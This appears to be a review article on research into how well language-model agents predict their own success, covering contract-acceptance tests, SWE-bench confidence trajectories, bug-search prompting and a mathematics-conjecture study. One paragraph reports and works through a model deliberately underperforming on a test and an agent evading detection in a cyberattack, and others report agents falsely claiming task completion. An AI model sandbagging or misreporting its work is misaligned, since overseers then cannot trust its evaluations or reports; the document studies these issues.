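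### Reasonable decisions from inflated estimates

A poor decision can come from a bad estimate or from acting badly on a good one. To find out which explained the models' poor decisions, Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted contracts when its estimate was above a cut-off and declined them when it was below. The cut-off could vary with how much money the model had made so far. Nearly all the decisions fitted this rule, so the researchers conclude that the models decided approximately rationally, given estimates that were too high.

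For someone who cares only about average profit, the cut-off in this experiment should be 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, which the researchers interpret as aversion to risk. With a cut-off of 75%, for example, losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one, because a 75% chance of a gain balances a 25% chance of a loss. Such a cut-off can explain how a small drop in confidence led to many more refusals. If a model with this cut-off lowers its estimates from 80% to 70%, it goes from accepting every contract to declining every contract.

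A high cut-off could also mean that a model partly discounts its own estimates. A model that treats a stated "70%" as closer to an even chance could sensibly decline a contract at that estimate even if it isn't risk-averse. The decisions alone can't distinguish discounting from risk aversion. The models also wrote the estimate and then the decision on a single line, which would have made it easy to keep the two consistent. The result is good evidence that the estimates and choices agree, but weaker evidence that the estimates reflect a belief that guided the choices.

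The cut-off for accepting a job depends on the stakes. If success earns G and failure costs L, accepting makes money on average only when the chance of success is above L / (G + L). The cut-off is 50% when G and L are equal, but 90% when a failed job costs nine times as much as a successful one earns. Overestimating an 80% chance as 95% does no harm in the first case, but in the second it leads the model to accept jobs that lose money on average.

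Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-prediction would also make some kinds of misuse more dangerous. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so it benefits from predicting which actions will fail. Overconfidence could also expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. Suppose it aims to score 40% and predicts that it could score 80%, so it spoils half of its answers. If it could have scored only 50%, it will score 25%, and the shortfall may reveal what it did.

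### Confidence that rises as the work goes on

Before starting a task, an agent can base its prediction only on the task description, so we might expect it to judge its chances better once it has seen how the work is going. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. They let each of ten OpenAI and Claude models run up to 70 commands per task. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every command and gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

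All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models were reliably better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first command: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

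The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative at first and then less so. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the early difference between the two groups later shrank. Several of these models regained some of their ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

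*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests why confidence might rise regardless of the result. An agent tends to justify the actions it has committed to rather than criticise them, which would make each step look like progress even when the agent was on the wrong track.

### Before, during and after 100 software repairs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose repairs change 107 lines of code on average. A fresh copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some of these copies saw only the task and the original software, others saw part of the work, and others saw the finished repair. None of them could run the code.

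| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Under the contract experiment's terms, GPT-5.2-Codex would earn an average of 46 cents per job if it succeeded 73% of the time, as it estimated. At a success rate of 35%, it would lose an average of 30 cents per job.

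All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than after it. But each had only 22 to 35 successes, so the AUROCs are imprecise. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences was statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three went in the same direction. But if there were no real difference, three independent results would all go in that direction one time in eight by chance, and these results aren't independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

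A finished repair can mislead the judge. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing a plausible-looking repair, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

Estimates made during the work differed from those made before and after it, falling steadily as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's fell on 97% of tasks and ended up below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell about as much on repairs that would succeed as on those that would fail. Claude's fell slightly more on the successful ones, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini's estimates may have been an exception, because their AUROC rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway point.

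These falling estimates seem to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. But the studies used different models, and Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read the record. A half-finished repair may look broken to that copy even when the work is going well. If its estimates are low for all unfinished work, they don't help anyone decide which jobs to stop.

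### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues also told some judges to search the finished repair for bugs before estimating its chance of success. In one case, a one-line repair had failed, but an ordinary review had given it an 85% chance because it looked like similar lines elsewhere. The judge that searched for bugs found that a later part of the program would discard the new information, and estimated the chance at 25%.

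| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review: overconfidence | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Bug search: overconfidence | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Ordinary review: AUROC | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Bug search: AUROC | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 95% interval for the bug search's AUROC | 0.42 to 0.68 | 0.43 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |

The instruction reduced overconfidence in all three models, but a model can become less overconfident without getting better at telling successful repairs from failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates nearly as much for successful repairs (11 points) as for failed ones (12 points). A user with a record of its results could have lowered the estimates herself without paying for the longer review, which cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

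The other two models may have found real faults in their search. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Even after the bug search, all three models' estimates had a larger average squared error than a constant estimate of 50% would have had.

Bias towards a model's own work doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a small comparison using 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 74% chance of success for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini also gave GPT's repairs the higher estimate, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT had the higher success rate of the two on the full set of tasks.

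### What the finished work adds

People in the dot-counting experiment judged their own performance more accurately after choosing an answer, but they had made their earlier predictions without seeing the task. The models had already read the task when they made their predictions, and in Kaddour and colleagues' study they had also explored the software. Seeing the finished work did not reliably improve the models' judgement.

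The dual-burden account plausibly explains this. A model tends to submit repairs that it judges correct, so a copy with the same knowledge will usually judge them correct too, whether or not they work.

But this account explains less about the initial overconfidence. Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before it had done any work, so it could not have been overlooking mistakes. It may have lacked the skill to see how hard the tasks were, which would extend Kruger and Dunning's argument from recognising errors to recognising difficulty. A general tendency to give high numbers would explain the figure just as well, and more simply.

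Kaddour and colleagues' sample is too small to establish that models judge worse after seeing the work. If they do, lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason, because an ideal judge can ignore extra information and so never does worse with it. The models would have to be misusing what they saw, perhaps by treating tidy code as evidence of correct code. This would be a fault in monitoring itself, of the kind McIntosh and colleagues looked for in people and didn't find.

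Training can improve these predictions, though it seems to help more with some than with others. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained small Qwen2.5 agents on the results of their own attempts at text-based games and simulated shopping. The trained agents could recognise from the first step which tasks they were likely to fail. They were worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Recognising a hard task and recognising a failing attempt may therefore be partly separate abilities.

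### Work that runs but misses its purpose

Agents get some reliable feedback while they work. A program that refers to a missing file will stop with an error message, and the agent can correct the mistake. But a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that used code to carry out business tasks and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. In one case, it assumed without evidence that damaged electronic parts belonged in a fridge and wrote working code based on that assumption.

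The researchers suggest that training on programming teaches models to treat a job as done once the code runs. If so, an agent could have good reason to be confident in its code and still be badly wrong about whether the job is done.

A mistake in data analysis may produce no error message. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested whether an agent could tell how far a conclusion depended on the choices made in reaching it. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the results of other runs was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none, so the estimates were less useful when a false conclusion was more likely.

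### Rating a whole kind of task

A user with thousands of similar cases may want to know whether a model is suited to that kind of case. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 31 sets of records on subjects such as flights, bank customers and patients. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predicted an outcome for each record, such as whether a flight would be late. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which measures how well they separated, for example, late flights from punctual ones.

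Each model first read a description of the task and rated, in three different ways, how well it would do. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, but the other three models' ratings had little or no relation to theirs. GPT-4o also did best on the tasks, with an average score of 0.77 against 0.66 to 0.72 for the others. Ren and colleagues suggest that models get better at predicting their performance as they become more competent. The dual-burden account would predict this, but the evidence here is one model out of four, and Barkan and colleagues found no such trend in two of their three model families.

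For all four models, the best guide to performance was how widely the predictions varied from one record to the next, which was more informative than asking the models. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores across the 31 tasks and 27% of the variation in Llama's. A model that gives almost every patient the same risk is probably getting little useful information from the records. A user can check the spread without knowing the correct answers, though performance was still poor on some tasks with widely varying predictions.

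Ren and colleagues also found that success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another that used the same records. They had GPT-4o-mini predict different facts about the same flights or patients, and only 19% of the variation in its scores was between sets of records. The rest was between tasks that used the same set. A model's track record in "medicine" or "transport" may therefore be too broad to predict how well it will do on a particular question.

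### How people compare

Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models how confident they were before and after answering trivia questions and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, who summarise the study, the models' confidence was generally at least as accurate as people's. Many models were more overconfident after the tasks than before them. Barkan and colleagues also describe a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that task difficulty affected models' calibration less than people's.

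These comparisons used short questions. Nobody has made the same comparison on long programming tasks, partly because hiring enough skilled programmers would be expensive, so we don't know whether people would predict their own success on the SWE-bench repairs better than the models did.

In *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026), 203 students who had finished their programming work reported which of 60 tasks they had mastered, and an oral examination checked their claims. All the overestimates were on the nine hardest tasks, where they made up 17.6% of claims. However, students could avoid overestimating by leaving a task unclaimed, just as they could by declining a contract.

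In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent whose suggestions could contain hidden defects. They were about as confident in their final program when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Seeing how their first program had performed did not make their confidence better calibrated in the next round. They spent much longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, so time spent was a better indicator of success than their confidence. A person supervising an agent can evidently have the same trouble judging its work as the agent does.

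### Models released in 2026

Newer models succeed at far more of this kind of work, but several are still poor at judging their results. In preliminary experiments for Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), agents rebuilt programs without seeing the original code, then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes estimating in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

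Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. This shift towards underrating may come from better work rather than better judgement. Opus 5 averaged about 97% on these tasks, so it had almost no room to overrate itself, and a model that guessed 86% every time would also have underrated itself on average. On one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both identified their work as poor but predicted scores of around 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

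The same researchers found a similar illusion in predictions of how long a task would take. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half, and neither model's guesses varied much with the task. Opus 4.8 seemed well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 seemed badly calibrated because it took 17.5. Giving Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more documentation and a chance to explore the task first did not make their time forecasts consistently more accurate. The researchers also tested two later models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on their sense of time, not their judgement of their success.

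AI companies publish long reports on new models, known as system cards, but these don't necessarily measure whether a model can predict its success on a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no section on this. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. On factual questions without access to sources, however, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Making fewer false claims of completion also doesn't show that a model can predict its success, since an agent can sincerely believe it has finished a job that it got wrong.

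The most demanding test of a recent model used unsolved mathematics. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis in August 2026, choosing only ones where it put its own chance of success at 50% or higher. They removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs, in a few weeks.

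| Stated chance of success | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The 51-point gap between the average estimate and the success rate probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence about mathematics in general, because the model chose the problems. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and its estimates vary widely but also average 10%. If it lists only the problems it rates above 50%, it will appear overconfident by more than 40 points on that list, even though it isn't overconfident on average across all 1,000. This is regression to the mean again, except that the sample was selected for high estimates instead of low scores.

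Selection also matters for users, because a model asked which jobs it can do will give a list of this kind. Its estimates may still help users choose among those jobs. Khaitan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71, but with only nine successes the true value could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. The successes also weren't all independent, since one argument settled three related problems. The model settled four of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75% chance. A mathematician who had tried only those 17 would have got nearly half of the solutions from a fifth of the problems.
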